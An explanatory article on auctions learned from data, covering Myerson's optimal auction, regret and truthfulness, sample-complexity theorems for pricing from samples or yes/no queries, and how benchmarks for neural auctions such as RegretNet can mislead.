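# Revenue-maximising auctions learned from data, and the benchmarks for judging them

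## The auction design problem and what a revenue benchmark is

An auction is a set of rules for selling goods to buyers when the seller does not know what they are willing to pay. A revenue-maximising auction earns the seller the most on average. Search engines auction advertising slots, and governments auction radio spectrum and treasury securities, so small differences in the rules can be worth a lot of money. For decades theorists worked out the best rules by hand, starting from an assumed distribution of what buyers would pay. Since the early 2000s computer scientists have also used programs to search for the rules, first with linear programming and from 2017 with neural networks trained on simulated buyers.

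An auction that earns 0.40 per sale can be judged only against the most that any auction could earn from the same buyers. Outside a few simple cases, nobody knows that maximum. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) solved the problem for a single item, but there is still no general solution for as few as two items and two bidders (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*). Much of the work on learned auctions is therefore about finding a fair benchmark.

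### Values, rules and truthful bidding

In the standard model, each bidder has a private value for an item, which is the most she would pay for it. "Private" means that learning a rival's value would not change her own. In Myerson's example of a painting, bidders may differ in how much they enjoy looking at it, which is a matter of taste, but they may also be unsure whether it is an old master or a copy, which is a matter of quality. When quality is uncertain, a rival's low value may suggest that the painting is a copy, which would lower everyone's value for it. The standard model includes only the differences in taste. It also assumes that the bidders' values are independent and that each follows a distribution F with density f, where F(v) is the probability that the value is at most v.

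An auction consists of an allocation rule, which turns the bids into each bidder's probability of getting each item, and a payment rule, which turns them into what each bidder pays. A bidder's utility is the value of what she gets minus her payment, and the seller's revenue is the sum of the payments. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Cole and Roughgarden, 2015) explains why comparisons use *expected* revenue. A minimum price raises revenue on some sets of bids and lowers it on others, so whether it helps overall depends on how often each case occurs. The distribution determines those frequencies, so optimal revenue is always defined relative to a particular distribution.

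Bidders may misreport their values, and whether this helps them depends on the auction's rules. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Overbidding changes the outcome for a bidder only when it makes her win at a price above her value, and underbidding only when it makes her lose an item she could have bought at a profit. Bidding her true value is therefore best for her whatever the others bid. An auction in which truthful reporting is always best in this way is called dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). A first-price auction is not DSIC, because the winner pays her own bid and so never profits from bidding truthfully. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], each bids half her value in equilibrium.

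Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) is weaker than DSIC. It requires only that truth-telling be best on average, provided that the other bidders are truthful and everyone knows the distributions. An auction is individually rational (IR) if no truthful bidder loses by taking part. Ex post IR requires this for every set of values, while interim IR requires it only on average, for a bidder who knows only her own value.

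Regret measures how far an auction is from DSIC. Fix everyone's true values and the other bidders' reports. A bidder's regret is the most she could gain by reporting something false:

regret = (utility from the best possible report) − (utility from the truthful report)

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) averages this regret over all value profiles, where a profile lists one value for each bidder. If every profile can occur, the average is zero exactly when the auction is DSIC. In a first-price auction with two truthful bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the winner could have bid just above her rival and kept the difference between their values, so the average regret is 1/6 per bidder. In larger auctions the best false report is hard to find, and a weak search understates regret.

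The revelation principle implies that restricting the search to truthful auctions doesn't reduce the revenue a seller can earn. If any auction has an equilibrium in which bidders bid below their true values, the seller can instead ask for those values, compute the lower bids on the bidders' behalf and apply the original rules to them. The outcomes stay the same, and reporting true values is now an equilibrium.

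### Myerson's auction for one item

The case of a single bidder already contains the main idea. The seller names a price r, the bidder accepts if her value is at least r, and expected revenue is r(1 − F(r)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

r − (1 − F(r))/f(r) = 0.

The left-hand side, as a function of the value v, is the virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). For values uniform on [0,1], F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is 2v − 1. This is zero at v = 1/2, so the best price is 1/2. The bidder accepts half the time, and optimal revenue is 1/4. The item is worth 1/2 to her on average, so even a seller who knows the distribution collects only half of that on average.

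With several bidders, the expected revenue of a truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the item, as long as a bidder with value zero neither pays nor receives anything. Let Q(v) be the probability that a bidder wins when she reports v. If her value rises by a small amount d, she could keep her old report and still gain d times Q(v). Under truthful bidding her utility must therefore grow at rate Q(v), so her utility at v is the area under Q from zero to v. Her payment is vQ(v) minus that area. Averaging over v and changing the order of integration turns her expected payment into the average of Q(v) times the virtual value, and summing over bidders gives the expected revenue. The term (1 − F(v))/f(v) in the virtual value is the information rent, the part that the seller must leave to bidders so that those with high values do not pretend to have low ones.

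The optimal auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, unless that virtual value is negative, in which case the seller keeps the item. The winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. The derivation assumes only BIC, but the resulting auction is DSIC and no winner pays more than her value. The strict and average conditions therefore give the same optimal revenue for one item with independent values. With several items the two optimal revenues can differ, so it has to be clear which condition a benchmark uses.

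If all bidders share one distribution, and its virtual value rises with v, Myerson's auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller does not sell. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021) work through the two-bidder uniform case in their survey *Learning in repeated auctions*. Without a reserve the seller earns the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The optimal reserve is again 1/2, since it does not depend on the number of bidders. Three things can then happen:

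- Both values fall below 1/2, with probability 1/4, and the seller keeps the item.
- Exactly one value exceeds 1/2, with probability 1/2. The winner pays 1/2, which contributes 1/4 to expected revenue.
- Both values exceed 1/2, with probability 1/4. The lower of them then averages 2/3, which contributes 1/6.

The total is 5/12, or 25% more than 1/3. The reserve halves each bidder's expected utility, from 1/6 to 1/12. For an arbitrary reserve r, the same sum gives 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³, which is fairly flat near its maximum. A seller who sets the reserve at 0.6 by mistake still earns about 0.405, a revenue gap of 2.7%.

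The effects have been larger in real sales. In 1990, New Zealand sold radio spectrum in second-price auctions with no reserve price. According to Nedelec and colleagues, the government expected about NZ$250 million but received about NZ$36 million, because the second-highest bid on many licences was far below the highest.

When bidders' value distributions differ, the optimal auction need not sell to the bidder who values the item most. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and another's is uniform on [0,2]. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2, so the stronger bidder wins only if her value exceeds her rival's by at least 1/2. This handicap discourages her from bidding as if she were weak. A second-price auction with a single reserve cannot reproduce it, and Cole and Roughgarden note that when bidders are not identical, the best such auction may earn no more than half of the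 optimal revenue.

The recipe works directly for regular distributions, whose virtual value never falls as v rises. Some of these also have a monotone hazard rate (MHR), meaning that f/(1 − F) never falls either. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are MHR. The distribution F(v) = 1 − 1/(v + 1) is regular but not MHR, because very high values are too common. The distinction matters mainly when the seller must estimate F rather than knowing it, because a sample can easily miss rare high values that may account for much of the revenue.

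For distributions that are not regular, Myerson added a correction called ironing. Nedelec and colleagues illustrate it with a mixture of uniform distributions on [0, 1/2] and [0, 1]. With equal weights, the virtual value climbs to 1/3 just below v = 1/2 and then drops to 0, so a bidder with a value slightly above 1/2 would gain by reporting slightly less. To remove the drop, the seller plots the revenue from a posted price against the probability of sale, replaces that curve with the lowest concave curve lying on or above it, and takes the slope of the new curve as the new virtual value. Here, every value between about 0.44 and 0.61 gets the same virtual value, about 0.21, and the seller breaks ties at random. The adjusted virtual value never falls as the value rises, so bidders cannot gain by misreporting, and the auction that uses it is optimal.

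Two of Myerson's warnings apply to learned auctions. The first is that independence between bidders' values is a strong assumption. In his example, two bidders each value the item at 10 or 100, and their values tend to match. The seller can then attach side bets to the bids and collect the item's entire expected value, 70. A bidder with a low value sometimes pays 30 and gets nothing, though she does not lose on average. If the seller may never pay bidders, the most it can expect to collect falls to 66⅔. The benchmark therefore depends on the constraints as well as the distribution. The second warning is "garbage-in, garbage-out". With private values, an auction designed for the wrong distribution is still truthful and individually rational, so the error only reduces revenue.

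### Two meanings of "learning from samples"

Papers on learned auctions nearly all speak of samples, but they describe two different situations.

In one of these situations, which most of the theorems concern, the distribution is unknown and data are scarce. In Cole and Roughgarden's formalisation, the seller sees m independent value profiles, commits to a truthful auction, and then runs it on a fresh profile from the same distribution. The benchmark is the revenue Myerson's auction would earn with full knowledge of that distribution. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which the seller's revenue comes within a stated fraction of the benchmark. The natural method is empirical revenue maximisation, which picks the auction that would have earned most on the sampled values.

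In the other setting, the distribution is known and a program can draw any number of values from it. Most neural-network studies use this setting. Dütting and colleagues state that the auctioneer knows the distributions, and they train their network, RegretNet, on 640,000 simulated profiles and test it on another 10,000. *ProportionNet* (2020), a later variant that adds fairness goals, describes RegretNet's setting in the same terms. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, describe this line of research as optimisation by sampling from a known distribution. The samples approximate an integral that nobody can solve on paper, and drawing more takes only machine time.

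A good result in one situation is little evidence of a good result in the other. A network that nearly matches the optimum after 640,000 draws from a textbook distribution can solve a hard optimisation problem, but a seller with 500 past sales has a different problem. The two situations are related. Dütting and colleagues prove that revenue and regret on the training sample carry over to fresh draws, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows, and they mention that around 5,000 training profiles also worked acceptably in their smaller settings. However, the theorem only bounds the difference between training and test performance, not the distance to the optimum.

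Comparisons between methods can also go wrong when the methods have different information. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) proposes a method that requires the exact distribution and compares it with a version of RegretNet that learns from samples alone. RegretNet earned less revenue with three to five bidders. The paper suggests that RegretNet may need far more training in those cases, but not having the exact distribution could also explain the gap, and the revenue figures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

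### Where a learned auction loses revenue

Suppose a learned auction is truthful and earns less than the optimum. Nedelec and colleagues split the revenue gap into an approximation error and an estimation error, following standard learning theory. They assume that the program really finds the auction that did best on the sample. Neural networks give no such assurance, so a third term is needed:

revenue gap = (optimum − best auction in the class) + (best in the class − best on the sample) + (best on the sample − auction actually found)

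Each term is an expected revenue under the true distribution.

The approximation error comes from searching too narrow a class of auctions. A program that searches only second-price auctions without a reserve loses 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12 in the two-bidder uniform case, however much data it has. The estimation error comes from having too little data. A program that searches over reserves and picks 0.6 because of an unlucky sample loses about 0.011. A wider class lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error, because it offers more ways to fit noise in the data.

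The optimisation error arises when the program stops at an auction that is not the best one available to it. This is hardly a concern for a single reserve price, because a computer can try every sampled value. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so the solver can get stuck in many places, and Dütting and colleagues say that theirs is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum. Jiang and colleagues say the same of GemNet, a 2024 network whose auctions are exactly DSIC. The optimisation error can even be negative, when the program misses the auction that best fits the sample but happens to find one that earns more from fresh bidders.

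Most experiments report only the total error. In simulations, researchers can make the estimation error small by drawing more values, so the remaining error comes mostly from the auction class and the optimiser. With real data, all three contribute.

### Revenue above the optimum

The revenue reported for a learned auction can also exceed the optimum. This happens when the auction is not quite truthful and the experimenter computes payments as though everyone bid honestly. The first-price auction is the extreme case. If two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] bid those values, the seller would collect the higher one, which averages 2/3, while the optimal revenue is 5/12. Real bidders would bid half their values, and the seller would get 1/3 on average.

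For one bidder and two items with values uniform on [0,1], Dütting and colleagues report revenue of 0.554, slightly above the optimum of 0.550. They attribute the excess to small non-zero regret, below 0.001. That is plausible, but chance could also explain it. Under the optimal auction, a single payment has a standard deviation of about 0.39, so an average over 10,000 test profiles has a standard error of about 0.004, as large as the excess.

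For two bidders and three items, a linear program on a coarse grid of values earned revenue of 1.53, while RegretNet earned 1.291. But the linear program had regret of 0.019 and broke individual rationality by 0.027 on average, because it rounded each bidder's values to one of five levels, so its higher revenue is not evidence that it is a better auction. A revenue figure should therefore be reported with a regret figure, which has to come from a thorough search for misreports that would benefit a bidder.

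### Four yardsticks

Studies of learned auctions use four kinds of benchmark, and an example of each is easy to compute in the two-bidder uniform case. Suppose a truthful learned auction earns 0.40 there.

| Yardstick | Example for two bidders uniform on [0,1] | Its revenue | The learned auction, at 0.40, earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | Second-price auction with reserve 1/2 | 0.417 | 96% of it |
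| Best in a class | Best pair of take-it-or-leave-it prices, offered to one bidder and then the other | 0.391 | 102% of it |
| Rival mechanism | Second-price auction with no reserve | 0.333 | 120% of it |
| Upper bound | Average of the higher value, since no bidder pays more than her value | 0.667 | 60% of it |

All four percentages describe the same auction.

The exact optimum is the only benchmark that shows how far an auction's revenue falls below the maximum. Myerson's formula gives this optimum for one item, but closed forms for several items are known only in special cases, mostly with a single bidder. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that researchers usually check that a network recovers these known solutions, then apply it where no solution is known. This check is useful, but it tests the method on the easiest problems. A network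 that does well with one bidder and two items may still fall short with five bidders and ten items.

One revenue benchmark is the most that any auction in a restricted class can earn, for example any second-price auction with a reserve. Dütting and colleagues compare RegretNet with the best auctions in two classes of truthful multi-item auctions. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, RegretNet earned 0.878, and the higher of the two benchmarks was 0.862. If a truthful auction earns more than the best auction in a class, the class is too narrow to include the revenue-maximising auction, but the comparison doesn't show how much more revenue is possible.

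A rival mechanism is any specific auction run on the same values, whether or not it is the best of its kind. The common baselines for selling several items are item-wise Myerson, which runs the optimal single-item auction separately for each item, and bundled Myerson, which sells all the items together as one. A learned auction that beats them improves on simple practice, but it can look better than it is if the rival is weak.

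An upper bound is a number proved to be at least the optimal revenue, and researchers can sometimes compute one without knowing the optimal auction. The crude bound in the table is far too loose to be useful because it ignores the information rent. For additive bidders, who value a bundle at the sum of its items, Jiang and colleagues certify tighter bounds, within 1.8% of the revenue of the best known DSIC auction for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two items. The revenue of any truthful auction is a lower bound, so the optimal revenue lies between it and the certified upper bound. An upper bound can also be used to identify false revenue claims. Jiang and colleagues find that the revenue reported for RegretNet can exceed the upper bound, which is impossible for a DSIC and individually rational auction.

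## Theory for one item: how much data reaches the optimal revenue

A seller with one item, one buyer and four past values (0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) can set a price by empirical revenue maximisation. The seller tries each past value as a price and posts the one that would have earned the most. A price between two of these values is never better, because raising it to the next value would have lost no sales.

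| Price | Sampled buyers who accept | Average revenue on the sample | True revenue if values are uniform on [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 0.300 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 0.525 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0.400 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0.225 | 0.09 |

The method picks 0.7. If the values came from the uniform distribution, a new buyer accepts that price with probability 0.3, so it earns 0.21 on average. The optimum is 0.25, so the revenue gap is 0.04, or 16% of the optimum. The in-sample figure of 0.525 is more than twice what any price can earn on average.

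An unlucky sample explains only part of that. On any sample, the chosen price earns at least as much as the price 1/2, whose revenue averaged over all possible samples is the optimum. In-sample revenue is therefore at or above the optimum on average, while the true revenue of the chosen price cannot exceed it. The revenue of a learned auction has to be estimated from values that were not used to choose it. With a thousand fresh values, the estimate for the price 0.7 would be about 0.21, with a standard error of 0.01.

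### How a theorem can bound an unknown gap

A real seller does not know the distribution, so it can calculate neither the 0.21 nor the 0.25. A theorem can still limit the difference between them. Write R(p) for the true expected revenue of price p and S(p) for its average revenue on the sample. Let p* be the truly best price and p̂ the price that did best on the sample. Suppose S(p) is within η of R(p) for every price at once. Then

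R(p̂) ≥ S(p̂) − η ≥ S(p*) − η ≥ R(p*) − 2η.

The middle step holds because p̂ earned at least as much revenue on the sample as p* did. The revenue gap is at most 2η, and proving this doesn't require knowing p* or R(p*).

For values between 0 and 1, S(p) is within η of R(p) whenever the share of samples at or above p is within η of the true probability. *Ironing in the Dark*, by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, bounds this error using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For any distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shares at all prices are simultaneously within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of their true probabilities, where m is the number of samples. Getting the gap below 0.01 with 95% confidence requires η = 0.005, which takes about 74,000 samples.

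The uniform distribution needs far fewer samples. A large-sample approximation gives an average gap of about 0.005 after 100 samples. The guarantee requires many more because it covers every distribution on [0,1], and much of the later research looks for tighter guarantees for narrower families of distributions.

### One or two samples

At the other extreme, the seller has seen only one value and posts it as the price. The survey *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2014) describes this as "using yesterday's bid as tomorrow's price". For any regular distribution, this price earns at least half of the optimal revenue on average.

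Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues (2018), in *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?*, give a short proof, which they credit to Dhangwatnotai and colleagues, that posting one sampled value as the price earns at least half the optimal revenue when the distribution is regular. The proof uses the curve of a posted price's expected revenue against its probability of sale, q. When the price is a randomly drawn value, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the expected revenue equals the area under the curve. For a regular distribution the curve is concave, so it lies on or above the triangle that joins its peak to the two ends of the horizontal axis. The triangle's base is 1 and its height is the optimal revenue, so its area is half the optimal revenue. For values uniform on [0, 1], the curve is q(1 − q), with an area of 1/6 and a peak of 1/4, so one sample earns two-thirds of the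 optimum.

*Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) shows that no deterministic one-sample rule can guarantee more than half the optimal revenue for regular distributions. It also shows that for MHR distributions, posting 85% of the sampled value guarantees 58.9% of the optimum, and no such rule can guarantee more than about 68%. The discount helps most when values hardly vary, because a price equal to one draw then sells only half the time, while a slightly lower price nearly always sells.

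A second sample can lower revenue. Babaioff and colleagues take a distribution in which every price from 1 to 10 earns 1, and place the top tenth of values in a narrow interval just above 10. Posting one sampled value earns 0.95 on average. Empirical revenue maximisation with two samples earns about 0.92, because it posts the higher value whenever that is at least double the lower one. It therefore posts prices just above 10 more often, and many buyers with values in that interval refuse them. Across all regular distributions, though, a second sample raises the worst-case guarantee strictly above one half of the optimal revenue. Babaioff and colleagues could not show that a third sample raises it again.

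Exact guarantees for small samples are still mostly missing. *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples* (Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos, 2026) reports that the best possible guarantee for MHR distributions is unknown when the benchmark is optimal revenue. The paper gives a solution for another benchmark, the buyer's average value, which a seller could collect only by charging each buyer her full value for the item. Posting the mean of m samples guarantees (m/(m+1))^(m+1) of that amount, and no rule guarantees more. The guarantee is 25% with one sample and 35% with ten, and it approaches 37% as m grows. For exponentially distributed values, even the optimal price earns only 37% of the average value, so a good price can score low against this benchmark.

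### How many samples a single buyer requires

With more data, the usual target is a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue. No finite sample size is enough to reach it for every distribution. Cole and Roughgarden give an example where the value is M² with probability 1/M and otherwise 0. Posting a price of M² earns M on average. But if M is much larger than the number of samples, every sampled value is probably 0, and the seller cannot tell what M is.

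Theorists therefore restrict the family of distributions. Huang and colleagues worked out the sample complexity for a single buyer, up to logarithmic factors:

- about 1/ε³ for regular distributions
- about 1/ε^1.5 for MHR distributions
- about H/ε² for arbitrary distributions on [1, H]

Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01, 1/ε³ is a million and 1/ε^1.5 is a thousand. For a seller who doesn't want to assume any of these families, Huang and colleagues weaken the benchmark by comparing the learned price only with prices that sell with probability at least δ. About 1/(δε²) samples are then enough for any distribution.

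The MHR figure is surprisingly low, because estimating the revenue of even one fixed price to within a fraction ε takes about 1/ε² samples. A seller can therefore find a nearly optimal price with less data than it would need to estimate that price's revenue that accurately.

The proof relies on two properties of MHR distributions. The optimal price sells with probability at least 1/e, and a price whose sale probability differs from the optimal one by d loses at least d²/4 of the optimal revenue. If a price earns a share Δ less than the best price, their sale probabilities therefore differ by at most 2√Δ. The seller estimates both revenues from the same samples, and an excess of high values inflates both estimates in nearly the same proportion. The worse price can therefore look better only if the number of samples between the two prices differs from its average by about Δm. That average is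 dm, and the number typically fluctuates by about √(dm). The mistake becomes unlikely once Δm is well above √(dm), which means m is well above d/Δ². Since d is at most 2√Δ, this threshold is at most 2/Δ^1.5, and setting Δ = ε gives the rate.

To show that regular distributions need 1/ε³ samples, Huang and colleagues build two similar distributions, A and B, with different optimal prices. Distribution A is F(v) = 1 − 1/(v + 1), whose revenue approaches 1 as the price rises. Distribution B matches A up to a cut-off, about 15.7 for ε = 0.01, and has a thinner tail beyond it. At this ε, a price comes within 3% of the optimal revenue for A only if it is above 32.3, and for B only if it is between about 10.3 and 30.4, so no price is within 3% for both.

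An algorithm that loses at most 1% on average loses more than 3% at most a third of the time. At least two times in three, its price therefore reveals whether the samples came from A or B. But only 6% of samples fall above the cut-off, and even there the two densities differ by at most about 13%. In general, only a share of samples proportional to ε carries any information, and each of those carries an amount proportional to ε². Any algorithm therefore needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples to tell A from B. Huang and colleagues' explicit formula gives a minimum of about 1,800 samples to guarantee 99% of the optimal revenue, but only about 8 to guarantee 95%.

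### Several bidders

With k bidders who each have their own distribution, the seller has to learn how to rank them as well as where to set a minimum price. Cole and Roughgarden study the empirical Myerson auction, which discards each bidder's very highest samples, treats the rest as her whole distribution, and runs Myerson's auction on the result. They prove that for regular distributions, a number of samples proportional to k¹⁰/ε⁷, times logarithmic factors, is enough. This shows that the number of samples needed grows at most polynomially in k and 1/ε, but the bound is too large to be useful for planning data collection. For five bidders and ε = 0.05, k¹⁰/ε⁷ exceeds 10¹⁶.

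Their lower bounds on the number of samples are proportional to k/ε for regular distributions and k/√(ε ln k) for MHR ones, where k is the number of bidders. This dependence on k was not obvious, because one sample per bidder is enough for a quarter of the optimal revenue, and if all bidders share one regular distribution, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal auction depends only on ε.

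The difficulty comes from bids higher than any in the sample. Cole and Roughgarden cut off each bidder's distribution at an unknown high point. A bid at the cut-off has a virtual value equal to the full bid, because there are no higher values at which the seller would have to leave the bidder rent. The same bid from a rival whose distribution continues further has a much lower virtual value. If neither bidder has bid that high before, the seller cannot determine from the sample which of them should win. With many bidders, there is often at least one such bid, and these bids bring in much of the revenue.

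Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, choose a class of auctions, then ask how much data it takes to find the best one in it. In a t-level auction, each bidder has t thresholds, and her level is the number of thresholds her bid reaches. The bidder with the highest level wins, a fixed order settles ties, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

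For two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], the best one-level auction offers a pair of take-it-or-leave-it prices and earns 0.391 in expected revenue. A two-level auction earns 0.412, or 99% of the optimal 0.417, when the bidder who wins ties has thresholds of 0.52 and 0.84 and the other bidder has thresholds of 0.50 and 0.68. More levels reduce the approximation error further, but they also add thresholds to estimate.

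Morgenstern and Roughgarden measure that flexibility with the pseudo-dimension. This is the size of the largest set of value profiles, each with its own revenue target, such that for every subset of the profiles, some auction in the class meets the targets on that subset and misses all the others. For t-level auctions it is at most proportional to kt log(kt). If values lie in [1, H], about H/ε levels bring the approximation error down to ε, and the number of samples needed then grows like kH³/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. This result covers irregular distributions, but the method is not computationally efficient because it has to search the class by brute force.

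*Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) closed most of the remaining gap between upper and lower bounds. The table lists its rates beside those for a single buyer, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Family | One buyer (Huang and colleagues) | k bidders (Guo and colleagues) | k = 5, ε = 0.05, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1/ε³ | k/ε³ | 40,000 |
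| MHR | 1/ε^1.5 | k/ε² | 2,000 |
| Values in [1, H] | H/ε² | kH/ε² | 20,000 |

MHR distributions are harder with several bidders than with one, because the exponent rises from 1.5 to 2. For the other two families, k bidders need only k times as many samples as one.

The algorithm underestimates bidders' values by design. Let q be the estimated probability that a bidder's value is at least v. For every v, the algorithm lowers q by roughly √(q(1 − q)/m), and then it runs Myerson's auction for the lowered distributions. The proof uses strong revenue monotonicity, which means that an auction that is optimal for some distributions earns at least as much when bidders' values turn out to be higher. The optimal revenue for the lowered distributions is therefore a lower bound on the auction's true revenue, and the rest of the proof shows that this bound is close to the true optimum. Relative to q,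 the correction is largest for rare high values, which are the most likely to mislead the seller. In earlier algorithms, the number of high samples to ignore depended on the family of distributions, whereas this algorithm works for all the families in the table without being told which one applies.

### Mistakes in ironing

For irregular distributions, the seller has to estimate both a reserve price and which intervals of bids to iron, and the right intervals depend on the shape of the whole distribution. Such distributions are common because many markets mix different groups of buyers.

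Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example with ten bidders, each of whom values the item at 5 with probability 1/10 and at 1 otherwise. The optimal auction irons the interval from 1 up to but not including 5, so it picks a winner at random if everyone bids 1. A lone bidder with value 5 would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning if she pretended to have value 1. The auction can therefore charge her 4.6, where a second-price auction would charge 1. Working through the cases gives the following expected revenues:

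- 3.45 with the correct interval
- 2.06 in a second-price auction without ironing
- 1.00 if the interval extends slightly past 5, because the auction then treats every bid as equal and always charges 1

An interval that ends slightly below 5 loses almost no revenue. Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore make their algorithm err on the low side for both the reserve price and the intervals. For k bidders with a shared distribution on [0, H], they prove that the algorithm loses at most 3kH√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The same caution would help any method that learns an auction from scratch, since a seemingly tiny error in the estimated distribution can lose most of the revenue.

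### Learning curves for one fixed distribution

Worst-case bounds let the hardest distribution change with the sample size m, but a seller faces one distribution and collects more and more data from it. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies that situation for one item and one buyer. Its learning curve is the expected revenue gap as a function of m for a fixed distribution. A worst-case bound gives the largest gap on any such curve at each m.

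Some algorithm eventually reaches the optimum for every distribution, even those that rule out any worst-case guarantee. It is empirical revenue maximisation with a cap: the seller considers only prices up to log m, so the range of allowed prices grows slowly with the sample. How fast the gap closes depends on the distribution:

- If the buyer has finitely many possible values, the gap shrinks exponentially.
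- If the possible values are discrete and form a closed set, such as whole numbers of cents, and some price is optimal, the rate is nearly exponential.
- If values are bounded, the gap shrinks slightly faster than 1/√m.
- If values are unbounded but some finite price is optimal, the rate is nearly 1/√m.
- If revenue approaches a finite maximum that no price attains, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

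For regular distributions with a finite optimal price, 1/√m beats the worst-case rate of about 1/m^(1/3), which is the 1/ε³ bound turned around.

Without a cap or a similar safeguard, empirical revenue maximisation can keep failing however large the sample. Hanneke and colleagues construct a distribution with possible values 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, in which the value 4^j has probability C/4^j and the remaining probability sits on 1. With C = 3/8, the price 1 earns 1 and every higher price earns at most 1/2. In a sample of size 4^j, there is about a 9% chance that two or more values are at least 4^j, in which case the price 4^j appears to earn 2 or more. The seller then posts a price that actually earns at most half the optimum. This happens with about the same probability for every large j, so more data does not make the failure rarer. The algorithm that achieves the near-exponential rate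 avoids this problem by favouring low prices. It moves to a higher price only if that price beats all the lower ones by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

These fast rates may be of little use at practical sample sizes, because their constants may depend on the distribution. Suppose one buyer in a hundred million values an item at a billion and the rest value it at 1. The optimal revenue is 10, but a seller that posts a price of 1 earns 1 and will probably not see a high-value buyer until it has sampled tens of millions of buyers. The gap eventually shrinks exponentially because there are only two possible values, but this does not help a seller with 10,000 samples. A worst-case bound has uniform constants, so it at least holds from a sample size that does not depend on the unknown distribution.

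### When the seller sees only yes or no

The theorems so far assume that the seller observes past values. A shop that posts prices learns only whether each customer bought. Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues (2021), in *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, point out that auctions can have the same problem, because a bidder without competitors may bid just above the reserve price to conceal what she would pay. They define a pricing query as offering a chosen price to a new buyer and observing whether the buyer accepts, and count how many queries a seller needs.

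One sampled value is enough for half the optimal revenue from a regular distribution, while one query guarantees nothing. With many observations the difference often shrinks. For an optimal price in [0,1] and a revenue gap of at most ε as an amount, Paes Leme and colleagues find these requirements, up to logarithmic factors:

| Family | Value samples | Yes/no queries |
|---|---|---|
| MHR | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε² |
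| Regular | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Arbitrary | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |

Regular distributions need only 1/ε² samples here, not 1/ε³, because the gap is an amount and prices have a known scale.

*Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) returns to measuring the gap as a share of the optimum. By this measure, no fixed number of queries is enough on its own, even for MHR distributions on [0,1], because the seller does not know whether typical values are near 1 or near a millionth. If the seller also has one sampled value, about 1/ε² queries are enough for MHR distributions and about 1/ε³ for regular ones, and these numbers are also needed. A rough hint about the scale can replace the sampled value, but a seller who knows only the range of values needs many more queries. For arbitrary distributions, *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026)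 proves that such a seller needs at least on the order of H/ε³ queries, where H describes the width of the range.

Jin and colleagues also remove the last logarithmic factor in 1/ε from the sample bounds for a single buyer. The number of samples needed is now proportional to log(1/δ)/ε^1.5 for MHR distributions and to log(1/δ)/ε³ for regular ones, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Earlier proofs bounded the error at each price separately and added up the chances of failure, which introduced the extra logarithm. The new proof bounds the relative error in the sale probability at all relevant prices together.

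Whether a seller can replace some samples with queries, which are easier to obtain, depends on the family of distributions. For quasi-MHR distributions, a relaxation of the MHR condition, the number of queries needed rises gradually as the number of samples falls. At ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the seller can use 10,000 samples and no queries, 1,000 samples and 100,000 queries, or 100 samples and a million queries. For MHR and regular distributions, however, a seller with a small fixed fraction of the samples that would suffice without queries still needs as many queries, up to a constant factor, as a seller with just one sample.

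### From a worst-case bound to one dataset

A company that has trained an auction on 500 past sales cannot use a worst-case bound to work out how far that auction is from optimal. The bound describes how a method performs across all the datasets it might have received, including under the hardest distribution in a family, but the company has only one dataset and one auction. The price of 0.7 at the start of this section came from a sound method and still lost 16%. The company's auction could also be much better than the bound suggests.

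The company would also have to know that the distribution of its buyers' values belongs to the family. It cannot establish from 500 values that a distribution is regular far out in the tail, where distributions A and B differed. Most published rates omit constants, so the company cannot tell from 1/ε³ whether 500 sales are enough for a given ε. The theorems also leave out optimisation error, which matters if the company trained a neural network. They assume that past and future values are independent draws from the same distribution, but demand can drift, and bidders may shade their bids to influence later prices.

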